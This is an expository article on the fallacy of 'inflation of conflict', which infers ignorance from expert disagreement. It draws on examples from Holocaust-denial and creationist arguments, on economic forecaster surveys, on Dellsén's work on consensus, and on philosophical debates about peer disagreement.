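# Inflation of conflict: inferring ignorance from expert disagreement

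## The argument and the source of its name

Inflation of conflict is an informal fallacy, a mistake in reasoning that a reader cannot spot from an argument's logical form alone. It is the mistake of concluding, because experts disagree, that nobody can know anything about the disputed matter or that the experts' whole field is worthless. The entry *Inflation of Conflict* in an online catalogue of fallacies gives the typical example of someone who argues that nobody should trust anything in climate science because scientists disagree about exactly how fast the sea will rise.

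Short definitions tend to join the two conclusions with "or", but a person could believe either one and reject the other. "Nobody can say how fast the sea will rise" is about one quantity, while "Climate science knows nothing" is about thousands of results, many of which have little to do with that quantity.

The catalogues differ over which conclusion the fallacy involves. The entry with the sea-level example mentions only the credibility of the field. In Don Lindsay's *A List Of Fallacious Arguments*, a web page of fallacies with examples, the arguer concludes from scholars' debate over a certain point that they know nothing, and that their field is "in crisis" or does not properly exist. The website Logically Fallacious, run by Bo Bennett, emphasizes the disputed point instead. A reader there asked whether people commit the fallacy when they decide that both political parties are wrong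 and respect politicians less as a result. The answer, in *Inflation to Conflict*, was that a big part of the fallacy is concluding that nothing meaningful can be said about the issue, and most people who disagree with politicians still have their own opinion about what to do. On that reading, a person who only loses respect for the experts has not committed the fallacy.

Anecdotal's anonymous entry *Inflation of conflict* uses the name differently, to mean exaggerating how much experts disagree, so that a broad consensus looks like an even split. That misreports what the experts think. In the usual sense, the error is in what someone infers from the disagreement, and the report of the disagreement can be accurate.

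### The missing premise

Bennett gives the argument its barest form in Logically Fallacious' *Inflation of Conflict*. Lightly reworded, it has two lines:

- Authority A and authority B disagree about issue X.
- Therefore, we can say nothing meaningful about issue X.

The premise is a fact about two people, while the conclusion is about what anybody at all can say. To get from one to the other the arguer needs something more, which usually goes unspoken. Written out, it is roughly that if any expert knows anything about a subject, all the experts agree on all of it. The argument then runs:

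1. Experts A and B disagree about some part of a subject.
2. If any expert knows anything about a subject, all the experts on it agree on all of it.
3. Therefore, no expert knows anything about the subject.

This version is valid, because if lines 1 and 2 were true, line 3 would have to be true. If we also assume that nobody else can find out what the experts don't know, the conclusion that we can say nothing meaningful follows too. The arguer's conclusion depends on how broad the "subject" is. If it is a single quantity, such as a rate or a date, the arguer concludes that nobody can conclude anything about that quantity, and if it is a whole discipline, that its experts know nothing about it.

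Line 2 is false in both cases. Bennett illustrates the case of a single quantity with a mother who tells her child to study for at least two hours a night and a father who thinks half an hour should be fine. The child decides that neither parent knows what they are talking about and doesn't study at all. But both parents think the child should study, and neither would accept less than about half an hour, so the child has picked an option that both parents reject. Such agreement is common on questions of "how much" or "how many", because an exact answer implies many looser ones. If one person believes a tree is 20 metres tall and another believes it is 22, they disagree about its exact height, but both believe it is more than 10 metres tall.

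The premise is even less plausible when applied to a whole discipline. Researchers in every active field disagree about some questions, so line 2 would rule out knowledge in every such field, including mathematics. The claims within a field also don't all depend on one another. Two historians who disagree about how many people died in a war can still know when it began.

The premise is probably tempting because it resembles the true claim that if two experts give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. Bennett writes that the existence of a disagreement is all we can infer from it, which is slightly too strict, since we can also infer that someone is mistaken. But we can't infer that both experts are mistaken, or that either is badly mistaken. One may be exactly right, or both may be off by too little to matter for many purposes. Bennett does allow an exception for disagreements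 that are critical in themselves, such as two doctors who each believe the other's medicine would kill the patient.

Bennett attributes the error to black-and-white thinking, as if anyone without the precise answer had no answer at all. This describes the error well when the dispute is over a single quantity, because the arguer ignores everything between exact knowledge and total ignorance. It fits less well when the argument attacks a whole field. That mistake is closer to the fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. Another reader of the site described an argument that treats a dispute over details as putting the whole thing in dispute, called it "appeal to conflict", and said creationists love it. The reply, in *Is this covered anywhere?*, suggested both composition and inflation of conflict, and both labels seem fair.

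Some fields still don't deserve respect. Elsewhere in the list, Lindsay dismisses iridology, the practice of diagnosing illness from the iris of the eye, as quackery. If iridologists know nothing, it is because their method doesn't work, and they would know just as little if they agreed about every patient. Catching somebody in this fallacy therefore removes one bad reason for thinking that the experts are ignorant, but it doesn't prove them right.

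### Two examples from Lindsay's list

Lindsay illustrates the fallacy with two disputes, one from history and one from geology. In the first, two historians debated whether Hitler killed five million Jews or six million, and a Holocaust denier argued that their disagreement made the denier's own death count credible. According to Lindsay, that count was between a third and a tenth of the known minimum. Lindsay does not name the historians or the denier.

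If the known minimum is the lower historian's five million, the denier's figure, which is three to ten times smaller, lies between 500,000 and about 1.7 million. The historians' answers differ by one million, while the denier's figure is at least 3.3 million below the lower of them, a gap more than three times as large. Both historians hold that the Nazis killed at least five million Jews. The denier's figure contradicts that claim, and the historians' disagreement over five or six million does not weaken it.

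The denier's argument has a second flaw. If the debate really did show that nobody can know how many people died, then nobody could know that the number was one million, either. To benefit from the disagreement, the denier has to treat the historians' figures as discredited but exempt another figure from the same doubt. This extra step is common enough to watch for. In Bennett's example about the age of the universe, the arguer treats a 6,000-year-old universe as a claim that deserves careful consideration.

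The geological example comes from *The Mythology of Modern Dating Methods* (1999) by John Woodmorappe, a young-earth creationist (someone who believes the Earth is only thousands of years old). Lindsay reports that on page 42 Woodmorappe writes that two scientists "cannot agree" about which of two geological dates is "real" and which is "spurious". Woodmorappe doesn't mention that the dates differ by less than one percent.

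Lindsay doesn't give the dates, but if one were 100 million years, the other would be within about a million years of it. That difference could matter a great deal to a geologist trying to work out which of two rock layers formed first, so the scientists could have had a real dispute with good reasons on each side. But their dispute doesn't support the claim that the Earth is young, because an age of 6,000 years would be too small by a factor of more than 16,000, whichever scientist was right.

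The two arguers go wrong in somewhat different ways. Anyone who hears the figures "five million" and "six million" can see how close they are, so the Holocaust denier has to rely on a bad inference. Woodmorappe's readers never learn how close the dates are, and the words "real" and "spurious" mislead them further by suggesting that one date is sound and the other is junk. His argument depends largely on this omission, which brings the passage close to the other use of the name, for making a disagreement look bigger than it is.

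### Where the name comes from

It is unclear who coined the name. The entry on inflation of conflict in Lindsay's list cites Woodmorappe's book, so in its present form it can't be older than 1999, although a shorter version with only the Holocaust example might be. Another entry links to a *New York Times* editorial from August 2007, so Lindsay was still working on the list years later. A copy on the website of the Complutense University of Madrid has the date 17 February 2016 in its file name, so the term "inflation of conflict" was in use by early 2016 at the latest, and older copies may well exist.

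None of this shows that Lindsay invented the name. At the top of the list, Lindsay remarks that several of the fallacies have Latin names and that the list mostly uses English ones, but doesn't indicate which English names were new. The list has the feel of early internet arguments, with its mentions of Usenet (a network of discussion groups older than the web) and a notorious "net.kook". People who argued with creationists and Holocaust deniers would have had use for a name like this one, but that is a guess about the setting and isn't evidence of who came up with the name.

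Bennett notes that people use the fallacy frequently on the internet but found no academic source for it. As of December 2026, online reference works cite one, "Disinformative Linguistics: Using Linguistic Science for Unethical Purposes" by Timothy Habick, which is the tenth chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Ethics in Forensic Linguistics*, edited by Nick and Blewitt (2026). The chapter can't be where the name began, because it came out ten years after the date on the Madrid copy.

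Inflation of conflict is not among the more than one hundred entries in the index of fallacies in *Historians' Fallacies*, by the American historian David Hackett Fischer (1970). The book is an obvious place to look for an older origin because it collected mistakes in reasoning from the work of professional historians and named many of them, and present-day lists of fallacies still cite it.

Someone may still have used the name in print before Lindsay did. Bennett's search didn't find it and Fischer's index doesn't list it, but that doesn't prove there was no earlier use. Fischer's own book calls this mistake the "fallacy of the negative proof", which a historian commits by finding no evidence of something and then declaring that it didn't exist.

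Fischer did attack two errors that resemble inflation of conflict. One is historical relativism, which Fischer describes as a popular delusion among historians from the 1930s onward. Relativists such as Charles Beard and Carl Becker stressed that historians write from within history and bring their own standpoint to it, and they doubted that anyone could know the past objectively. Fischer grants that no historian can know the whole of the past as it happened, but argues that it is wrong to conclude that objective historical knowledge is impossible. The relativists confused two meanings of "partial". They reasoned that because every account is partial in the sense of incomplete, every account is also partial in the sense of false, but an incomplete account can still be true as far as it goes.

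The relativist and the Holocaust denier both leap from "not everything" to "nothing", but from different starting points. The relativist argues that every account is incomplete and written from a standpoint, which would be true even if every historian in the world gave the same account of the French Revolution, whereas inflation of conflict requires experts to disagree. Fischer also complains that relativists exempted themselves and their friends from their own doctrine, a complaint that fits the denier rather well. Beard, for instance, made an exception for economic interpretations of history.

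The other related error is what Fischer calls the black-or-white fallacy. It concerns vague words such as "hot" and "cold", which have no sharp line between them, so any line people draw is arbitrary. Fischer sees two ways to go wrong. Some people decide that because the line is arbitrary, there is no real difference between light grey and dark grey. Others forget that they drew the line themselves, and treat light grey as white and dark grey as black. Fischer's example of the second mistake that comes closest to inflation of conflict is from the historian Lewis Namier, who left the bibliography out of a book on eighteenth-century politics because nearly every document from the period had contributed something to it. A select bibliography would have been a sensible middle course. Fischer reduces Namier's reasoning to the claim that since he couldn't list all the sources, there was no need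 to list any.

"Not all, therefore none" is the pattern of inflation of conflict, so Bennett's use of black-and-white language is understandable. But Fischer classifies the error as a distortion of meaning, and the proposed remedy is to define one's terms and keep to the definitions. That would help a little with Woodmorappe's "real" and "spurious", but not with the Holocaust denier's argument, which contains no vague words. "Five million" and "six million" are already clear, and the way to answer the denier is to point out that both figures rule out the denier's own.

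## How to find what a disagreement leaves standing

A reader can look for a reply like the one to the Holocaust denier in any dispute among experts by working through five steps:

1. State the disputed question exactly.
2. List what all the sides accept.
3. Compare the spread of the experts' answers (how far apart they lie) with the distance from those answers to the conclusion the arguer wants.
4. Check who counts as an expert on the question and how many of them hold each view.
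5. Ask whether the experts could share an error, meaning a mistake that they all make in the same direction.

The first three steps are usually quick. The other two take some knowledge of the field, and you may conclude that the experts could well all be wrong.

### The question and the common ground

Some disagreements disappear once someone states the question. Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Why do experts disagree?*, imagine a person who reads in one place that coffee is bad for the heart and in another that it prevents type 2 diabetes. The two claims seem to conflict, but they could both be true. The experts may not disagree about anything, even if the person still finds it hard to decide whether to drink coffee.

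Other disputes contain several questions. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column by a risk-communication consultant, opens with that year's American debate over replacing the health insurance law known as Obamacare. Some experts cared mainly about poor people losing their coverage and others about saving taxpayers' money. They also disagreed about the facts, and their factual views suspiciously matched their priorities. Those who worried about coverage tended to think the savings were exaggerated, while those who liked the savings expected fewer people to lose coverage. The debate involved at least three questions: how many people would lose coverage, how much the government would save, and which of these matters more. Health economists have no special authority on the third question, so their disagreement about it is not evidence that they are ignorant about the first two.

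Once the question is exact, it is easier to see what the sides agree on. If their answers are numbers, the common ground is whatever follows from both the highest and the lowest. In other cases, finding the common ground takes more reading. Finnur Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* discusses a dispute among climate scientists over whether global warming had recently "paused" and, if so, why. Climate sceptics cited the dispute as a reason to distrust climate science in general. Yet nearly all the scientists on both sides accepted that human activity had contributed significantly to warming since the mid-twentieth century. A reader should check that each side really accepts such a claim, because people arguing about one thing often don't mention their other disagreements.

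### Comparing the spread with the distance

In an example from Logically Fallacious, scientists give two ages for the universe, 13.7 billion years and about 13 billion. The arguer, who wants an age of 6,000 years to be considered, emphasizes the difference of "almost a billion years".

If we treat the two camps as two experts, the mean of their answers is 13.35 billion years, and each answer lies 0.35 billion years from it. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 0.35² = 0.1225, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.35 billion years.

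A short piece of algebra connects this spread to how wrong the experts are. Suppose that *n* experts give answers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, that *m* is the mean of their answers, and that *t* is the truth. We can split each expert's error into two parts:

*x*ᵢ − *t* = (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives:

(*x*ᵢ − *t*)² = (*x*ᵢ − *m*)² + 2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

Now average this over all the experts. The middle term drops out, because *m* − *t* is the same for everyone and the distances *x*ᵢ − *m* add up to zero (the answers above the mean cancel those below it). That leaves:

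average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

In words, the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers.

For example, if the true age is 13.8 billion years, the experts' errors are 0.1 and 0.8 billion years. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.64, which average 0.325. The mean of the two estimates is off by 0.45, which squares to 0.2025. Adding the estimates' variance of 0.1225 gives 0.325 again.

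Disagreement does support part of the arguer's case, because it sets a minimum for how wrong the experts are on average, and that minimum is higher when they are further apart. The squared error of the mean can't be negative, so the average squared error can't be smaller than the variance. Whatever the true age is, the experts' typical error (the square root of their average squared error) is at least 0.35 billion years.

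An age of 6,000 years lies about 13.35 billion years below the experts' mean, which is 38 times the standard deviation. This is only a ratio of two distances, and nobody can turn two answers into a probability that the universe is young. If the universe really were 6,000 years old, the average squared error would be about 178.3, and the variance of the experts' answers would still be 0.1225, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Both camps would share almost all of the error. Their disagreement is no evidence of a shared error, so anyone arguing from it to a young universe needs a separate reason to believe there is one, such as a demonstration that the dating methods don't work.

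The same disagreement can matter a lot for a different conclusion. A cosmologist who needs the universe's age to within one percent can't get it from these two answers, and they don't settle whether a proposed age of 13.4 billion years is right.

### Counting the experts

So far the two answers have had equal weight, but a thousand people might hold one and a single person the other. The range, the gap between the highest and lowest answers, is especially sensitive to a single outlier. If 99 cosmologists say the universe is 13.7 billion years old and one says it is 6,000, the range is nearly 13.7 billion years, even though almost everybody agrees. Bennett adds, without giving evidence, that when experts have very different views on a scientific issue, at least one of them is very often speaking outside their field.

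Excluding everyone who dissents would be cheating, since any field is unanimous once its dissenters no longer count as experts. The test of expertise has to be one a reader can apply before knowing a person's answer, such as their qualifications or their published research on that particular question.

Journalists can hide how many experts are on each side of a disagreement by giving the sides equal time, a practice critics call false balance. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* cites a well-known count of climate science abstracts. Of those that took a position on human-caused warming, 97.1% endorsed it, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were explicitly uncertain. Counting abstracts gives only a rough guide to the number of scientists on each side. Still, a television debate with one guest for and one against would suggest an even split, when about 51 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming for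 every one that rejected it.

A large majority of experts is good evidence only if its members looked at the evidence themselves. As *Expert Disagreement* points out, if each expert believes something because the others do, their reasoning is circular, and outsiders learn very little by counting them.

Dellsén concludes from this that a theory can be better supported when a few experts reject it than when none do. Suppose a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, but not what the other 49 think. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all of the 49 copied the majority. Otherwise, each of the 49 judges independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If groupthink tends to produce near-total agreement, the theory is best supported when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. Acceptance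 by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

This is because 49 people who judge independently, and are each wrong one time in ten, have only about a 0.6% chance (0.9⁴⁹) of all being right. Copying easily produces unanimity, so a layperson who hears that experts are unanimous should become more suspicious that they copied one another. Dellsén made up the numbers to illustrate the point, and different ones would give a different peak. The argument also doesn't apply where there is no reason to think that experts might be mistaken, as with the roundness of the Earth. But it shows that a few dissenters can be what we should expect when experts are doing their job.

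### Errors that experts share

The main limit of comparing spread with distance is that calculating the variance requires only the experts' answers, while calculating the error of their mean also requires the true value. Answers of 13.69, 13.70 and 13.71 have the same small spread whether the true value is 13.7 or 20.

Experts have sometimes agreed on things that were badly wrong. In the early twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered "N-rays", a new form of radiation similar to X-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing them, and N-rays became widely accepted in French physics, even though they don't exist. Dellsén suggests that the others accepted them because of Blondlot's standing.

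*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) examines a quarterly survey of professional economic forecasters in the United States. For fourth-quarter forecasts of the next year's inflation, the standard deviation across forecasters averaged 0.68 percentage points from 1969 to 1981. The group's mean forecast fell short of actual inflation by an average of 4.56 points, nearly seven times as much. Misses of that size are surprisingly large, so perhaps we shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact figure. The direction of the error is clearer, since the group underestimated inflation 38 times out of 46 across four forecasting horizons. Anyone who treated the spread as a margin of error would have been far too confident.

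Zarnowitz and Lambros give plausible reasons why forecasters' predictions bunch together. Forecasters use the same public data and similar models, and they talk to one another. A cautious forecaster may also prefer being wrong with everyone else to risking being wrong alone. With any group of experts, it is worth asking whether they all depend on one dataset or one untested assumption, and what one of them would risk by disagreeing. The possibility of a shared error doesn't show that they have made one, but it does make the closeness of their views weaker evidence that they are near the truth.

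### Whether spread tracks uncertainty

Spread might still be useful as a rough sign of how unsure the experts are. Economists often use it that way, because most surveys ask forecasters for a single number and not for their confidence in it. In the survey that Zarnowitz and Lambros used, forecasters gave a best guess and also divided 100 percentage points of probability among one-point intervals, such as growth of 8.0 to 8.9 percent. Zarnowitz and Lambros matched 3,378 of these probability forecasts with best guesses by the same people, including only forecasters who had answered at least 12 of the 51 surveys.

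They could then compare the disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. The table gives both as average standard deviations, in percentage points, for annual growth in gross national product (GNP, in current dollars) and for inflation.

| When the forecasters answered | GNP: spread of best guesses | GNP: individual uncertainty | Inflation: spread of best guesses | Inflation: individual uncertainty |
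|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of the year before | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| First quarter of the year | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Second quarter | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Third quarter | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the forecasters were closer to one another than their own uncertainty would suggest. By the third quarter, the spread of the GNP forecasts had shrunk by two thirds, while individual uncertainty had fallen by less than a fifth. It is less clear whether spread and uncertainty rose and fell together from year to year. The eight correlations between them ranged from −0.29 to 0.76, and four were positive and statistically significant at the ten percent level, but each of the eight was based on only 10 to 13 years of data.

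Later researchers mostly found a weaker link between disagreement and uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, used the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2017, in which a little over 40 forecasters per round predicted growth, inflation and unemployment. They measured how far each forecaster's best guess was, on average, from everyone else's, and the width of the middle half of the forecaster's own probability distribution. The distance explained almost none of the variation in the width. This may be partly because uncertainty was largely a lasting trait of each forecaster, whereas disagreement rose and fell for everyone at once and increased sharply during the financial crisis.

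The link between spread and uncertainty could depend on circumstances. Rich and Tracy describe a model by Lahiri and Sheng (2010) in which forecasters start with different beliefs and then all see the same public information. The model implies that spread is a better guide to uncertainty in calm times than in volatile ones. Rich and Tracy tested this by comparing the years before 2008 with those after 2009, and found no meaningful link in either period. They report an exception in a Bank of England survey, where spread and uncertainty were strongly correlated once the data included the crisis, mainly because both jumped when it began. So a sudden large increase in spread may indicate greater uncertainty even if small movements don't.

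Another problem with the American data is that the forecasters' apparent uncertainty depends on how wide the questionnaire's intervals are, as Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) show in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*. When the survey's organisers halved the intervals for one measure of inflation in 2014, forecasters went from spreading their probability over four intervals on average to using about five, though they would have needed eight to express the same uncertainty. Their measured uncertainty dropped sharply, while it stayed fairly stable for two other inflation measures whose intervals hadn't changed. Knüppel and Pavlova name Lahiri and Sheng's results among those affected. This is less of a worry for Rich and Tracy's results, because the European survey has kept its intervals the same width.

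Forecasters' own uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to their accuracy. Rich, Song and Tracy, in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, found that changes in one didn't correspond to changes in the other. All this evidence comes from economists forecasting a year or so ahead, and other fields may differ. But it gives a reader little reason to treat close agreement as confidence, or a wide spread as an admission of ignorance. If experts have published ranges or probabilities for their own answers, those show their uncertainty more directly.

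### Disagreement as a sign of independence

Outsiders can rarely check directly whether experts copy one another. Dellsén argues that the experts' other disagreements offer some indirect evidence. If experts argue about many things in their field and still agree on one theory, that is a reason to think they don't just follow one another, and so a reason to trust them about the theory.

Here is a small example. A layperson learns that the experts in some field agree on a theory, and on that basis thinks it 70% likely that their evidence justifies it. The layperson then learns that the same experts disagree about several other theories in the field. Suppose that such disagreement is 80% likely if the agreed theory is justified, and only 40% likely if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the theory is justified becomes:

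(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 0.82

The probability has risen from 70% to 82%. If the layperson had found that the experts also agreed about those theories, it would have fallen to 0.14 / 0.32, or about 44%.

The argument depends on the 80% being larger than the 40%. Dellsén proves that disagreement elsewhere strengthens the case for the agreed theory exactly when such disagreement is more likely if the consensus is justified than if it is unjustified. Probability theory doesn't guarantee that this condition holds, but Dellsén thinks it does because experts who agree on an unjustified theory probably have a low bar for agreeing, and so would tend to agree about other things too.

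This seems right for many fields, but not all. Suppose that iridologists argue constantly about which part of the iris corresponds to the liver, but all agree that the iris reveals disease. They could agree on this without having low standards, because people who doubt the basic idea don't become iridologists. Their disagreements might then be just as likely whether or not the basic idea is justified, in which case the layperson should stay at 70%. If careless fields argue more than careful ones, so that the two figures swap places, the probability falls to about 54%. Dellsén considers whether experts might follow the crowd on one theory and have some special reason for not doing so on the others, and answers that this explanation is more complicated and therefore worse. But the explanation is simple for iridologists, because people who join the field already accept the basic idea and needn't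 agree about the liver.

Dellsén also limits the argument to factual questions and to disputed theories in the same field as the agreed one, so physicists' disagreements about God lend no support to physics. The conclusion is only that the experts' evidence justifies the agreed theory. Evidence can mislead everyone who relies on it, so even experts who think for themselves could share an error.

Dellsén argues that experts can disagree without being irrational, since they often have different evidence or background beliefs, and even a rational person can make an occasional slip. This is a reply to the objection that perfectly rational people with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion, so disagreement is a sign of irrationality, and we shouldn't trust irrational people even when they agree. Even where none of Dellsén's explanations applies, a disagreement shows at most that some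 of the experts are irrational. The others also accept the agreed theory, presumably for good reasons.

### How lay people react

Scientists have worried about how the public would react to their disagreements. In the 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists to report on safe levels of exposure to atomic radiation. According to a historical study that Dellsén describes, the panel's 1956 report stated an agreed position on the main questions but left out how much its members disagreed on related ones, such as how to calculate the results, apparently because they feared losing authority.

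Some evidence suggests that the fear is reasonable. Deroover and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagler (2021), who followed participants over time and found that exposure to conflicting health information made them less receptive to unrelated health messages. This resembles the version of the fallacy that dismisses a whole field, although people can stop listening to health advice because they are tired of it, without concluding that the experts know nothing.

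*Expert Disagreement* summarizes a 2015 study of why people think experts disagree. Participants who had little education, or who felt they didn't understand an issue, tended to blame incompetence. Those who felt more knowledgeable usually blamed financial or ideological bias. Only the most educated and cognitively able participants gave the subject's irreducible complexity and randomness as the biggest reason. Deroover and colleagues report, from studies including one by Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), that lay people don't seem to distinguish between a less competent expert and one who used a different research process.

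The questionnaires may partly explain this. Deroover and colleagues note that such studies typically offer people three or four explanations and ask how likely each one is, which gives respondents little chance to show that they have thought of others. Deroover and colleagues combined published research with interviews of experts and identified ten causes of disagreement. Some concern the experts themselves, such as their competence and interests, and others concern the type and availability of evidence or the uncertainty of research. What a reader should infer depends on the cause. If two nutritionists disagree because one works for a sugar company, the reader may have good reason to discount that nutritionist's answer, but if they disagree because they have studied different groups of patients, both may have found something true.

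## How to tell when disagreement warrants suspending judgement

Sometimes, even after the five steps, the experts seem equally good, their answers exclude one another, and the little they agree on doesn't help with the reader's question. The reader may then do best to suspend judgement, which means neither believing nor disbelieving any of the answers. This is more modest than inflation of conflict. Someone who suspends judgement today about which of two drugs works better can still expect a trial to settle it next year, and can keep trusting doctors about other things.

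### The ancient sceptics' argument

Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to suspending judgement in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Members of his school trained themselves to find an equal and opposing argument for every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. In the mode of disagreement, the sceptic points to an "interminable conflict" among ordinary people and philosophers, which leaves us unable to choose a side.

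An opponent might reply that somebody could settle the conflict, so Sextus asks whether it can be decided. If it can't, we have to suspend judgement. If it can, the opponent must say what would decide it, and any proof the opponent offers will itself need a proof. The chain of proofs then goes on for ever, circles back to the claim in dispute, or stops at a bare assumption, whose opposite the sceptic has just as much right to assume. Sextus concludes that we must suspend judgement about everything.

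It is reasonable to suspend judgement when nothing could decide a dispute, because then nobody has grounds for taking a side. But requiring a further proof for every proof is too strong. It also undermines claims that everyone accepts, so it hardly depends on disagreement. Two carpenters who disagree about the length of a shelf can measure it, since both trust the tape. A sceptic can still demand proof that the tape is accurate, but that doubt doesn't come from the carpenters' disagreement. Their disagreement gives them a reason to suspend judgement only until they measure the shelf.

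### How many experts can be right

A more recent argument is based on how many experts can be right when they disagree. If no two of their answers can both be true, the experts who are right can't outnumber the largest camp. When experts split 40/30/20/10 among four such answers, at most 40% of them are right. Only 10% are right if the least popular answer is true, and none are if the true answer is one that nobody proposed. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers has to be true, so an even split means that exactly half the experts are right.

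In *Doubts about philosophy*, Grundmann cites a survey in which 36.3% of philosophers accepted Platonism (the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist) and 40.8% accepted nominalism (the view that they don't), so at most 40.8% of them were right.

Brennan (2010) bases a sceptical argument on splits like these in *Scepticism about Philosophy*. He argues that a person who has no philosophical opinions, and who wants to gain true ones as much as to avoid false ones, should use a method only if it is more likely than not to lead to the truth. Brennan imagines ten theories of consciousness, each supported by 10% of philosophers. Even assuming that one of them is true, a newcomer who studies the subject and ends up more or less at random with one of the ten has about a one in ten chance of being right. Brennan compares philosophers to people who board random flights out of Dallas hoping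 to reach São Paulo. A few hundred will get there, but philosophers are worse off than the passengers because the passengers at least know where they have landed.

With the 40/30/20/10 split, a newcomer who joins each camp with probability equal to its share has at most a 40% chance of being right. If each answer's chance of being true also equals its camp's share, the newcomer's chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Both figures are below Brennan's 50% threshold.

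The limit is correct, but it applies to the share of experts who are right, not to the probability that a particular answer is true. The evidence for the 40% camp's answer could be overwhelming. The limit also depends on what we count as getting the question right. Suppose we treat each of the four answers as a separate claim that every expert accepts or rejects. If the largest camp is right, its members judge all four claims correctly. Everyone else accepts one false answer and rejects the true one, so they judge two claims correctly. On average, experts judge 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 of the four claims correctly, or 70%.

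When experts give four incompatible answers to a question, someone who rejects all four is right about at least three. Walker, in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo* (2022), recommends rejecting every view in many disputes with three or more rival views. This is an alternative to suspending judgement, and it makes sense only if each answer is more likely to be false than true.

A low average on one question also doesn't show that the experts are bad at others. Lo Guercio points out in *A puzzle for philosophers* that when people use the same method and reach conflicting answers, this shows at most that the method is unreliable on that topic. Surgeons who split evenly over whether to operate may all have diagnosed the patient correctly.

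The experts' average reliability also doesn't apply to each expert. Goldberg (2009), in *Reliabilism in Philosophy*, examines the worry that philosophers' beliefs on contested matters don't come from reliable methods. In a passage Grundmann quotes, Goldberg argues that if philosophers share a few methods and don't mostly arrive at the truth, it would be incredible for any of those methods to be reliable. Grundmann replies that a basketball team can score with half its shots even if one player always scores and another always misses.

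This reply is less convincing if all the players are equally good, so Grundmann adds a second example. Two philosophers give opposite answers to six yes-or-no questions, and each gets three right. One uses method 1 on the first three questions and method 2 on the rest, while the other does the reverse. Method 1 gives the true answer every time. The example is contrived, but it shows that even equally good experts who disagree about everything could have a perfect method among them. It shows only that this is possible, whereas Goldberg claimed that a reliable method was unlikely. An outsider who wanted to benefit from the perfect method would also have to identify it, and couldn't do so by counting opinions.

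### Two diners and a restaurant bill

Other philosophers have studied disagreements between just two people. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another works out $45. The two have done this many times before. They usually agree, and when they don't, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired or unusually confident tonight, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should regard $45 as about equally likely.

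Her answer of $43 doesn't show that her friend slipped, because the friend could argue the same way from $45. Christensen's rule is that people should look for an explanation of the disagreement that doesn't rely on their own reasoning about the disputed question. Apart from her calculation, she has no reason to think that the mistake is her friend's.

Her case illustrates the equal-weight view, which Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) also defends. On this view, people should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as their own. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and competent on the question as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains that the diners split the difference between their levels of confidence, not their answers, so they needn't believe that the share is $44.

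Both diners can also stay sure that the share isn't $450, since both calculations rule it out. Christensen considers a variant in which the friend answers $450, which is more than the whole bill. The other diner can dismiss that answer, because checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not made that check. Neither diner should conclude that nobody can know the share, because one of them can check it on a phone.

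Richard Feldman, quoted in Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, holds that if two equally sensible and careful people have reviewed the same information and reached opposite conclusions, neither point of view is privileged, so both people should suspend judgement. Kelly accepts this for two people whose equally reliable thermometers give different readings, but rejects it as a general rule because it leaves out the evidence the people started with.

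In one of Kelly's examples, the evidence makes it rational to be 30% confident in a hypothesis. Two people misread it, and one becomes 70% confident and the other 90%. If they split the difference, both will be 80% confident. The equal-weight view seems to imply that this is now the rational level, although they have only averaged two mistakes. Kelly thinks the original evidence should still lower their confidence. Defenders of the equal-weight view answer that each person has received real, if misleading, evidence from the other. Similarly, a logician with a subtly flawed proof can reasonably be confident in it after a capable colleague has approved it.

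Kelly's point matters most to people who can assess the evidence. A layperson who can't has little to go on except the experts' opinions. Grundmann makes a related distinction between taking part in a disagreement and observing one. Participants already have a view, but an observer with two equally reliable sources and no majority to follow has no basis for choosing between them. Suspending judgement is therefore easier to justify for an outsider than for the experts.

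In larger groups, the number of people on each side matters. Grundmann argues that if 98 peers share your view and one rejects it, you needn't suspend judgement. The argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

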